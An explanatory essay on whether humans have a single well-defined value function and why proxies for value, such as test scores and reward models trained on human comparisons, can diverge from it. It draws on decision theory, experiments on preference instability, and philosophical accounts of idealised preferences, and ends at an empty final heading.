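# Whether humans have a well-defined value function, and why proxies for value diverge at extremes

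## Preferences, utility functions and proxies

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems act according to human values. Much work in the field assumes that each person, or humanity as a whole, has one underlying value function, V, which gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Nobody can measure V directly, so engineers train their systems on something they can measure, such as the ratings that paid workers give to a chatbot's answers. A measure or learned function that stands in for V is called a proxy, U.

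Critics attack this picture in two ways. Some accept that V exists but argue that a proxy that matches V in ordinary cases will diverge from it at extremes, where a system that searches hard for high scores tends to end up. Others deny that V exists, because human values are underdefined, changeable and open to manipulation. These are different problems, although either may lead a machine to do something people object to. A proxy can diverge from V only if V exists. If several proxies fit everything that is true of a person equally well, and nothing determines which of them is V, better measurement will not solve the problem.

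### From rankings to numbers

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, such as tea above coffee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls it a subjective comparative evaluation. "Tea is good" does not express a preference, because it mentions neither a person nor an alternative to tea. Scholars disagree about what underlies a preference. Many economists take it to be simply a disposition to choose, while most philosophers take it to be a judgement that explains the choice.

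A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the preferred option always has the higher number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), one exists for a finite set of options exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two options, the person prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity means that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. When both hold, the options can be ranked from worst to best, possibly with ties, and numbering the ranks in order gives a utility function.

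Completeness requires that a person be able to compare any two options, such as a world where two more people learn to read and a world where two more people reach the age of sixty. If preferences are dispositions to choose, this requirement is trivially met, because someone forced to choose will pick something. But if preferences are judgements, it is stronger than it looks, because the person may not have judged how the two worlds compare.

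Numbers assigned from a ranking alone give only the order of the outcomes, which is not enough for decisions under risk. An even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Renumbering the best outcome from 5 to 10 does not change the ranking, but it raises the second gamble's average to 5, above the first's.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

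The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern solved this problem in 1944, building on a method that Frank Ramsey had suggested in 1926. They asked how people rank lotteries as well as certain outcomes. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. This person can choose between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as prizes, and we adjust the odds until the two options seem equally good. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok gets a value of 3/4 on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1.

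The theorem gives four axioms under which this procedure works for every lottery at once. The first two are completeness and transitivity, now extended to lotteries. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. In the reference wiki of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, Demski explains this as being able to reach any point between two gambles by mixing them with the right probability. Independence requires that if B is at least as good as A, replacing a chance of A with the same chance of B never makes a lottery worse.

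Some people doubt the continuity axiom because many feel that no odds could make them stake their life for ten dollars. The usual reply is that those same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, despite the tiny risk of a fatal accident.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the person can be represented as maximising expected utility, which is the average of some utility function u over the possible prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The function is unique except for its unit and zero point, which can be chosen freely, as on a temperature scale. Multiplying every value by a positive number and adding a constant therefore gives a function that represents the same preferences. For example, multiplying the holiday values 0, 3/4 and 1 by 4 and adding 1 gives 1, 4 and 5, which describe the same traveller.

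The unit and zero of each person's utility function are arbitrary, so comparing two people's functions does not show whose gain is larger. Two travellers can rank every destination and every lottery the same way even if one would be delighted to visit Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option. Adding up people's utilities to describe the values of humanity therefore requires a further assumption about how to compare people, which the theorem does not supply.

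The theorem also assumes that preferences are consistent in the four ways listed. It gives no reason to think that human preferences are, and experimenters have repeatedly found people who violate the axioms.

### Why a cycle has no utility function

Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A. A utility function for her would need u(A) > u(B) and u(B) > u(C), which together imply u(A) > u(C). But she prefers C to A, so it would also need u(C) > u(A), and therefore no such function exists.

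The collector's preferences can cost her money as well. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, she enters a shop with stamp A, willing to pay ten cents for each swap she likes. The dealer gives her C for A, then B for C, then A for B. She now has stamp A again but is thirty cents poorer, and the dealer can repeat the cycle. Philosophers call this a money pump, and many take it to show that cyclic preferences are irrational. The argument assumes that she will keep finding each swap worth paying for, however much she has already spent. Even if it succeeds, it concerns how people ought to rank things, so the collector can still have cyclic preferences despite losing money on every round.

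Even careful people can have cyclic preferences. A buyer might prefer car A to B for its speed, B to C for its safety, and C to A for its beauty, because those features stand out in each pairing. Larry Temkin has argued that transitivity does not apply in such a case. John Broome replies that if the pairing changes how the buyer sees a car, a full description of the option should include the pairing. "A beside B" and "A beside C" are then different options, and the cycle disappears. This keeps the preferences consistent, but ranking cars within pairings is less informative than ranking the cars themselves. The more context each description includes, the less we can infer from one choice about the next.

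### What a well-defined value function requires

The statement that humans have a well-defined value function combines four requirements:

1. A consistent ranking of outcomes exists.
2. The facts about the person single out one such ranking.
3. The ranking stays the same over time and however someone phrases the question.
4. The ranking extends to situations unlike any the person has met.

A person could meet some of these and fail others, for instance by holding a perfectly consistent ranking this year and a different one next year. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem directly addresses only consistency. Its uniqueness clause determines the utility numbers once the preferences are known, but leaves open whether anything determines the preferences.

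It is easy to find a utility function consistent with someone's behaviour if it doesn't have to be the only one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A sensible utility function that ranks apples above oranges explains the purchases, but so does a degenerate one that assigns a value of one to exactly that sequence of purchases. If any function that fits past behaviour counts as a person's value function, then everyone has one, but we learn nothing from it.

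Gaps in a person's preferences raise the same issue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds. Some gaps can be resolved in exactly one way, for example when the person already has a complete preference but has not reflected enough to find it. Others can be resolved in several ways, so the outcome is undetermined. Still others cannot be resolved, as might be the case for someone asked to choose between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. Only gaps of the first kind are compatible with a single V. Many decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, hold that rationality requires only that a person *could* fill the gaps without breaking transitivity. Someone who meets this standard may still have many possible completions, each equally faithful to their existing preferences.

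Some psychologists and philosophers hold that people construct an overall preference when asked for it, from whichever reasons come to mind. If so, their answers would depend partly on how and when they are asked, which makes it doubtful that their preferences are stable.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a preference records which option a person favours but not why. Two people may both prefer a quiet village to a city, one for the silence and the other for the low rent. They will disagree about a silent but expensive village, and nobody could have predicted this from their earlier agreements alone. Predicting preferences in unfamiliar situations matters most for machines that search widely, since they are the most likely to find options that nobody has ever had to judge.

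### Proxies, errors and Goodhart's law

A school's average score on a standard test is a proxy for how good an education it gives. Let U be that score, V the quality of the education by the standards of the parents who send their children there, and X the error, so that U = V + X. Suppose one school gives an education worth 60 but scores 68 because its teachers drill pupils for the test, so X is +8. Another gives an education worth 66 but scores 63, so X is −3. An inspector who ranks the schools by score puts the worse one first. Calculating X requires putting U and V on a common scale, because the unit and zero of V are arbitrary.

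Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once it is used as the target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tend to collapse when governments use them for control. The best-known wording came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Some of the standard evidence comes from schools. *Better Tests Don't Guarantee Better Instruction*, published by ASCD, an association of educators, reports that gains on high-stakes tests do not appear to carry over to lower-stakes ones, although they should if pupils had learned more. Measures fail partly because people respond to being measured. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models people who alter their own data, at some cost, because they know an algorithm will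 judge them by it. Since 1975, writers have distinguished four ways a measure can fail, of which such gaming is one.

The law assumes that the goal is known, but in real cases it is not always settled. Around 1970 the schools of Texarkana, in the United States, hired contractors to teach struggling pupils and paid them by the rise in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. Most observers rightly thought this scandalous, since scores rose without the learning they were supposed to indicate. Observers did not agree on whether a teacher may coach pupils on similar questions from other tests. Such coaching cannot be called a failure of the proxy without knowing what the schooling was for.

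### Why the existence of V matters for machines

The main methods for teaching machines what people want presuppose something like V. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list three, all of which treat human preferences as well described by a reward or utility function. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts from people's comparisons between pairs of answers. Direct preference optimisation uses such comparisons to adjust a model without training a separate reward model.

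In reinforcement learning from human feedback, labelers mark the better of two responses from a language model. Engineers then fit a reward model, which gives each response y a score r(y). The standard formula sets the probability that a labeler prefers y to z at exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(z))). Engineers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The reward model is a U, and fitting it yields scores even if the comparisons didn't come from a consistent ranking.

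A majority of labelers can have cyclic preferences even when each labeler is consistent. For example, one labeler might rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This pattern, which matches the stamp collector's preferences, is called a Condorcet cycle. The scores that best fit these votes are equal for all three responses, so the reward model predicts an even split on every pair, although the labelers split two to one.

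Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. They also showed that when at least three labelers draw their rankings at random from a broad family of distributions, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Real labelers do not form their opinions at random, so the theorem does not establish how common cycles are in practice. It also counts only against a single V for a group that disagrees, and does not settle whether each member has one.

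If there is a single V, X is an ordinary error that engineers can hope to shrink with more comparisons or better questions. But if more than one V fits people's preferences equally well, X has no definite size. Suppose the parents have never settled how much imaginative writing should count against arithmetic. Two weightings might fit everything they think equally well, yet the education at the school that scored 68 is worth 60 on one and 72 on the other. The test then overstates the school's value by 8 or understates it by 4, and further testing can't settle which. Somebody has to choose a weighting, and if neither the parents nor the engineers do, it will be whatever the training process happens to produce.

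## Experiments on preference stability since 1950

In most experiments on whether people have settled preferences, the experimenter asks for the same judgement in two ways and compares the answers. The two versions differ only in something that should not matter, such as the order of the questions. People who consulted a fixed ranking would give matching answers, apart from occasional slips.

### Question order in opinion surveys

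In 1948 pollsters asked Americans whether the United States should let Communist reporters come in and send home the news as they saw it, and whether a Communist country like Russia should let American reporters do the same. When the question about Communist reporters came first, 37% of respondents would admit them, but 73% would when it came second (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018, *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*). Each person heard the questions in only one order, so no one was observed changing their mind. But if the two groups were alike, at least 36% of Americans would have answered differently had they heard the questions in the other order.

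Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley published these results in 1950, and later writers cite them with slight variations. *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014) and Stuart Armstrong's *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* (2017) both give the lower figure as 36% rather than 37%, a difference that rounding could explain. Armstrong's essay, which brought the survey into the debate about AI, puts support for the American reporters at 90% when their question came first and 66% when it came second. It also describes the respondents as Americans of 1950, but that is the year the results were published, not the year of the poll.

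Howard Schuman and his colleagues explained the shift by a norm of evenhandedness. They reasoned that people who have just said Russia should admit American reporters see that it would be unfair for the United States to keep Russian reporters out. Smith (1982), in *Conditional Order Effects*, found support for this explanation in later data. Asking first about Russian reporters lowered support for letting American reporters into Russia only among people who had just refused to admit the Russians, so mentioning the topic alone cannot have caused the change. When Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980, the effect was considerably smaller.

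Stark and colleagues tested the same explanation between 2013 and 2015, in a project that surveyed 25,640 people in twelve countries. They asked whether labour unions, and whether businesses, should be free to spend money on helping or defeating political candidates. If fairness causes the shift, question order should matter only where people already favour one side. In the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and Britain, people were more willing to let unions spend than businesses, and asking about unions first raised support for businesses. In Denmark and Taiwan, people favoured businesses, and asking about businesses first raised support for unions. Order made no difference in Germany, Norway and Sweden, where people treated the two alike. Only Iceland did not fit this pattern. The American shifts were between five and six percentage points, compared with ten and seven in a 1947 poll.

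The respondents in these surveys favour one side and also believe in fairness, and the order of the questions affects which of these values they apply. They seem to lack a settled way of weighing one against the other, which a single value function V would have to include.

Some order effects may simply come from how people interpret the questions. When asked first whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion, 80% of people in one of the German samples said yes. Only 60% said yes after a question about abortion when the baby is likely to have a serious defect. Perhaps people who have just considered birth defects assume that the next question excludes such cases, in which case they are answering a different question and their preferences could be stable. But this explanation requires that people find a birth defect the better reason for an abortion,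 and Stark and colleagues found the effect even in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, where people found the two reasons equally good.

### Allais's choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais used two choices to challenge the independence axiom. In the first, a person can take 100 million francs for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, the person can take an 11% chance of 100 million or a 10% chance of 500 million, with nothing otherwise. Many people take the certain 100 million in the first choice and the chance of 500 million in the second.

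No utility function fits both answers. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first answer requires u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100), which simplifies to 0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500). The second requires 0.10u(500) > 0.11u(100). The two choices differ only by an 89% chance of 100 million, which both options in the first choice include and neither option in the second does. Under the independence axiom, a chance shared by both options should not affect which one a person prefers.

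In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave 72 people a version of Allais's choices with smaller sums. In the first choice 82% took the certain sum, and in the second 83% took the larger but slightly less likely prize. In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues gave the questions from the 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries and reproduced 94% of the results, though often with smaller effects. Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko reviewed 81 experiments on Allais's choices in 2022 and judged the pattern fragile. It tends to appear when the sums are large and hypothetical, and some designs reverse it.

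The choices Allais predicted count against a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, but a person could make them and still rank every lottery completely and transitively.

### Choosing one bet and paying more for the other

Preference reversals cast doubt on whether people have a consistent ranking of options. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets with nearly the same average payoff. Each pair had a safe bet, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1 (average $3.95), and a long shot, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2 (average $3.94).

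In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates were shown pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot, and chose which they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Of the students, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83% never made it. The students rated their preferences just as strong where they later reversed as where they didn't, so they were not simply indifferent between the bets.

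The two answers form a cycle like the stamp collector's. Suppose a student prefers the safe bet to the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. The student then prefers the safe bet to the long shot, values the long shot the same as $6, prefers $6 to $4, and values $4 the same as the safe bet.

A second experiment, with 66 students who named buying prices, produced fewer reversals but showed where they came from. Across 49 pairs, students chose the safe bet more often when the long shot carried the larger loss (a correlation of 0.82), but the size of the loss made no difference to their prices. The ratio between the two prizes correlated with which bet they priced higher (0.55) but not with which they chose (−0.03). Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. People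 who choose between two bets have no such starting point. Later researchers tracked eye movements and found that people looked more at probabilities when choosing and more at amounts when bidding.

In the third experiment, only 14 men took part, for real payoffs. They went through the choices and prices three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. Six still reversed their preferences at every opportunity, and five did so sometimes. The experimenter then interviewed eleven of the men and pressed them to resolve the conflict between their answers. Six did so after a little persuasion, and three only after he explained how he could use their answers as a money pump. Two refused, insisting that both answers expressed their true feelings.

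In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found preference reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, who were more used to gambling than students. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that careless experimental design caused the effect. But their students reversed in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet, and in 70% when the bets were for real money.

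### Frames and anchors

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 students, 72% chose the certain programme. Another 155 students read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of these students chose the certain programme. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently under the other description.

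Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014 as part of a project with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. They found the effect again, at about half its original size (0.60 standard deviations against 1.13). David Mandel argued that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, in which case the two descriptions are not equivalent. In his own experiments, published the same year, the effect disappeared when the descriptions specified exact numbers.

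In a 2003 study, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students to write the last two digits of their social security number as a dollar amount, and to say whether they would pay that amount for each of several products. The students then named the most they would pay for each. Those with numbers in the lowest fifth offered about $16 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the highest fifth about $56. Yet most students, whatever their number, offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one.

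Ariely and colleagues found a similar pattern when they paid people to listen to an unpleasant noise. They first asked some participants whether they would listen for 10 cents, and others whether they would listen for 50 cents. The 50-cent group later demanded about 60 cents on average, against about 40 for the 10-cent group, and both groups asked for more money when the noise lasted longer. The researchers called this combination coherent arbitrariness. People's valuations are consistent with one another, but an arbitrary starting price sets their overall level. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in 2014 and found a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant, so starting prices may influence valuations less than the original results suggest.

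Coherent arbitrariness means that a person's preferences can be consistent without being unique. A student who saw only one anchor would give an orderly set of prices, from which an economist could construct a utility function. A different social security number would have given the student a different anchor and led to a different, equally orderly function, and nothing in the student's earlier preferences would favour either one.

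### Are preferences constructed or discovered?

Paul Slovic concluded in 1995 that people often construct their preferences while answering a question, from whatever the task makes prominent, such as a prize, a probability, a possible death or a number they have just seen. On this view, when a person's answers conflict, no further fact determines which one is the real preference.

Some researchers reply that the person has a real preference and reports it with errors. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a simple version of this idea. Suppose a single true preference lies behind both choosing and pricing, and people misreport it at a fixed rate in each task. Let *p* be the probability that someone truly prefers the safe bet. Then

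p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)),

where *a* is the share of cases in which people both chose the safe bet and priced it higher, *d* the share in which they did both for the long shot, *b* the share in which they chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher, and *c* the share with the opposite reversal. In the first experiment these were 8.5%, 45.9%, 42.5% and 3.1%, which makes p(1 − p) about 0.29. But p(1 − p) can never exceed 0.25, the value it takes when *p* is one half. No true preference of this kind could have produced the data, and the other two experiments also gave impossible values.

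The test assumes that people are equally likely to make a mistake whichever bet they prefer, but pricing errors could be lopsided. A careless seller might ask anything up to $16 for the long shot but would be unlikely to ask more than $4 for the safe bet, so mistakes would tend to give the long shot the higher price. Collins and James (2015) explain reversals by a combination of random choice and the difference between choosing and pricing.

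Noise is a better explanation for a pattern closely related to Allais's, in which people switch to the riskier option when the experimenter divides all the chances of winning by the same number. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so a random error of a given size reverses the choice more often. More people then pick the option they like less, although nobody's ranking has changed. Christina McGranaghan and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 by asking 900 people for valuations instead of choices, and found no systematic preference for switching.

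Plott offered a different defence in 1996, the discovered preference hypothesis. He argued that people have stable preferences but need practice, feedback and incentives to find out what they are. He thought that people respond impulsively to an unfamiliar task at first and behave more consistently as they gain experience. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most gaps in preference can be resolved in exactly one way under Plott's view, but possibly in several under Slovic's.

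The best evidence for Plott's view comes from auctions. In *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996), Cox and Grether had people bid for bets repeatedly and see the results. Reversals appeared in the first round as usual, but after five rounds most people's bids agreed with their choices, and the remaining reversals no longer ran mainly in one direction. This partly explains why Grether and Plott's incentives had failed in 1979, since their students had money at stake but little chance to learn.

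People can become consistent with practice without having held the final preference from the start. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found in 2003 that people in repeated auctions moved their bids towards the previous round's price. They may have been learning what others would pay instead of what the bet was worth to them. A better test is whether people who start with different valuations end up with the same one. Ariely and colleagues ran repeated auctions for their unpleasant noise. Bids within each group converged over the rounds, but groups that had started from different anchors stayed apart. In that case, practice made people agree with others in their group without leading them to a common value they had held all along.

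### Where answers stay the same

Many answers barely change with question order. In most of the countries that Stark and colleagues surveyed, support for legal abortion in the case of a serious birth defect was almost the same in either order, even though support in the other case moved by as much as 21 points. Comparisons between countries were even more stable. For the four questions, the correlation between national results in the two orders ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, so a researcher would have ranked the countries almost identically either way. Schuman and Presser concluded in 1981 that order effects are neither pervasive nor rare.

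Attitudes to risk in everyday life also show some stability. In 2017 Renato Frey and colleagues gave 39 measures of risk-taking to 1,507 adults and retested some of the adults six months later. People's descriptions of their own willingness to take risks were fairly stable, but their behaviour in laboratory gambles was much less so. This suggests that experiments with unfamiliar bets may exaggerate how unstable people's preferences are.

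One would expect people to waver most on matters they have thought about least. Schuman and Presser asked Americans about proposed laws that hardly anyone had heard of, and 30% gave an opinion anyway. When the question offered "no opinion" as an answer, the share fell to 10% or less. The difference presumably came from people who had no view to measure.

Direct tests have given less support to the idea that question wording and order mainly affect people with weak views. Smith found that question order had its largest effects on people in the middle of two attitude scales, and suspected that many of them had no firm views. On one scale they were less likely to have voted, as this would suggest (33% had not, against 22% of all respondents). On the other scale they were no less likely to have voted, and they were not less educated or more likely to answer "don't know" on either scale. Smith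 called the explanation plausible but unproven. When Jon Krosnick and Schuman compared people with strong and weak attitudes in 1988, they found that strong attitudes gave little general protection against changes in a question's wording or order. Some of the largest shifts were in answers about abortion, a subject people are likely to have considered before.

Experimenters also look for instability where they expect to find it. Lichtenstein and Slovic paired bets with nearly the same average payoff, and a small change in procedure is most likely to reverse a preference when the options are close in value. They did not ask their students to choose between the safe bet and a certain $400, but the students would no doubt have taken the $400. People may well have a stable core of preferences, made up of comparisons like that one and commitments they would keep however the question was worded.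 The experiments do not rule this out, but such a core would be only a partial ranking, and many different utility functions would fit it equally well.

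## True values as what people would want on reflection

Someone who believes in V can accept all of these experimental results, because V could be what a person would want after learning the relevant facts and thinking carefully about them. On this view, people can be mistaken about their own values, and they make such a mistake when they contradict themselves in an experiment.

### The fully informed self

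*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who thought that the better of two options for a person is the one she would prefer for its own sake if she were fully acquainted with both. In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt turned this into a test for individual desires. A person repeatedly and vividly pictures the facts that bear on a desire, and the desire counts as rational if it survives. Someone who wants to become a surgeon because people admire surgeons might lose that desire after repeatedly picturing the night shifts.

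One difficulty is that a fully informed person has different needs from an ignorant one. A tourist who knew every street in Rome would not want a map, yet ordinary tourists need one. In his 1986 version, Peter Railton avoids this by asking what the informed self would want the actual self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. An informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids instead. Philosophers call this informed self an ideal adviser.

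Brandt and Railton both hold that informed desires *make* something good for a person rather than reveal a value that was already there. On this view, there is no independent answer to check those desires against.

Reflection does remove some inconsistencies, as it did for most of the men whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed. But there is more than one way to break a cycle. The stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can give up any one of these preferences, which leaves her with the ranking A, B, C or B, C, A or C, A, B. The cycle costs her money, so she has a reason to give up one of the preferences, but this doesn't give her a reason to choose any particular one.

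### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) describes a procedure for resolving such conflicts. Rawls designed it for principles of justice. It has since become the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*.

The method starts from considered judgements, which a person makes when well informed, calm and without a stake in the answer. Rawls also let people discard judgements in which they had little confidence. The person then looks for general principles that explain the remaining judgements. When a principle and a judgement clash, the person may revise either, and continues until the principles and judgements agree. In a narrow equilibrium, the principles fit the initial judgements with only small corrections. In a wide equilibrium, which Rawls preferred, the person has considered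 every principle that might plausibly fit and all the relevant arguments, and may have changed their mind completely. Even firm convictions, such as opposition to religious intolerance, are fixed only provisionally.

Rawls doubted that anyone could reach this ideal state, and he left open whether there is only one such equilibrium. If V is whatever a person would value in wide equilibrium, whether V is unique depends on the answer.

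### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, extended the idea from one person to all of humanity. He wanted to specify what a superintelligent machine should aim for without letting its programmers impose their own morality. His answer was that it should work out what people would want if they met several conditions, which he illustrated with an imaginary man called Fred:

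- **They knew more.** Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in the relevant sense he wants box B.
- **They thought faster.** With another week to think, or a better brain, Fred would find a simpler way to get what he is after.
- **They were more the people they wished they were.** Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he also hopes to become someone free of hatred, who would be horrified by the murder. The machine should not count the murder among Fred's wishes.
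- **They had grown up farther together.** The machine should model people arguing with and influencing one another, because nobody develops their values alone.

The machine should act only where the results converge and people's wishes support each other. It should also extrapolate only the desires people want it to extrapolate, and interpret them as people want.

Yudkowsky expected the procedure to run into trouble, and named three quantities for the machine to track. Spread is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, muddle is how much they contradict each other, and distance is how hard it would be to explain them to the person today. Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are as well as how many people share them, so a strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. The machine should need much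 more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. If people's distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand, that is a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have, but not to fill our lives with more. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine should call a programmer or shut down.

Two days after writing the essay, Yudkowsky decided that some of these rules did not belong in the machine's starting instructions, and he called the text already obsolete. He now saw the procedure only as a starting point, whose first task would be to determine what procedure humanity would like to replace it with. He acknowledged that different reasonable starting definitions might all lead to the same final one, or might lead to different ones, each acceptable by its own standards. He did not claim that there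 was a unique V to find, and he thought it unlikely that a single moral theory would suit everyone.

### When the order of reflection matters

Suppose Nadia has not decided how much to favour her family over strangers. She will read an argument that kinship makes no difference to how much a person's suffering matters, and she will spend a year nursing her father. The table shows how the argument and the nursing each affect the three views she might hold.

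| Nadia's view beforehand | After reading the argument | After nursing her father |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided | Impartial | Family first |
| Impartial | Impartial | Impartial |
| Family first | Family first | Family first |

If she reads the argument first, she becomes impartial. She then nurses her father devotedly and concludes that every patient deserves such care. If she nurses him first, she comes to put her family first, then reads the argument and thinks its author has overlooked something important about love. In both cases she ends up with the same information and has made no mistake of fact or logic. Both views are stable, since neither rereading the argument nor another year of nursing would change them.

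V is unique only if all acceptable paths of reflection end at the same values. Nadia has two acceptable paths with different endpoints, so "what she would want on reflection" does not pick out one set of values. If the argument were powerful enough to make her impartial even after she had come to put her family first, that one entry in the table would change, both orders would end at the impartial view, and V would be unique on this question. Whether a person's paths converge therefore depends on their psychology, and this is hard to test because nobody can put the same person through both orders.

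Simulations offer some indirect evidence. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) programmed agents to adjust a rule to a series of cases, each represented by a string of yes-or-no features. When an agent's rule conflicted with its intuition about a case, it could ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the rule, or tolerate a looser fit between the two. Every agent reached an equilibrium, but they tended to reach different ones, and could do so even when they started with much in common, such as the same rules or the same intuitions.

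The two researchers deliberately made equilibrium easy to reach, and they expect real people to find convergence harder. Their agents worked alone, though, and the researchers suspect that real communities agree partly because their members talk to each other. Yudkowsky's requirement that people grow up together would provide that conversation. But conversation might produce agreement only within each group, as in the repeated auctions for an unpleasant noise, where bids converged within groups but still differed between them.

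### The adviser as a stranger

Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that an ideal adviser cannot compare whole lives in the way the theory needs. The essayist Gwern reconstructs the argument in *Against utilitarianism*. Descriptions of a life are not enough, because some things can be learned only by experience. If the adviser lives the lives one after another, the earlier ones affect how it experiences the later ones. Someone who remembers being a film star cannot find out what it is like to live contentedly in a village and know nothing else. If the adviser forgets each life before starting the next, it will judge each from a different point of view, and these judgements may conflict.

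Gwern replies that the argument requires an adviser who never errs, a standard that no moral theory could meet. This reply helps with easy comparisons, where a rough judgement is good enough, but less with close ones. The adviser can be wrong only if there is a right answer, and the adviser's preferences were supposed to determine that answer.

*Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, by Krister Bykvist, gives a simpler case of conflicting points of view. Someone would prefer to be single if they were married, because they would develop exacting ideas about marriage, but would prefer to be married if they were single, because their standards would be more relaxed. An adviser could know all this and still need a standpoint from which to rank the two lives.

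Connie Rosati raised two more objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) explains in the review *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. In the first, a man freely points out his friends' faults. To understand how this hurts them, his adviser needs an empathy that the man lacks, and may therefore want him to be kinder. But the man might not care what an empathetic version of himself would want, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate cake because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would enjoy it. Rosati also doubted that the adviser could have a settled character. Fully appreciating both a sympathetic life and an obtuse one takes two different kinds of person, and an adviser who could be either might have no personality on which to base a preference.

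Norlin thinks Rosati showed only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He also suggests a more modest adviser, who knows everything the person is capable of knowing. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) answers the worry about authority by counting people's ideals among the things that move them. If the blunt man would like to be kinder, the advice reflects something he already cares about. If he has no such ideal, Rosati's objection still applies.

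In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith developed this worry further, though he had leaned towards defining value by what an idealised self would want. He argued that a being with full information would need a mind far beyond any human's, and imagined a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, but cannot explain why in terms Carlsmith would understand. It tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. By assumption, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same process of idealisation. He could not say whether this other self had discovered something precious or lost touch with everything he cares about.

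### Who chooses the idealisation?

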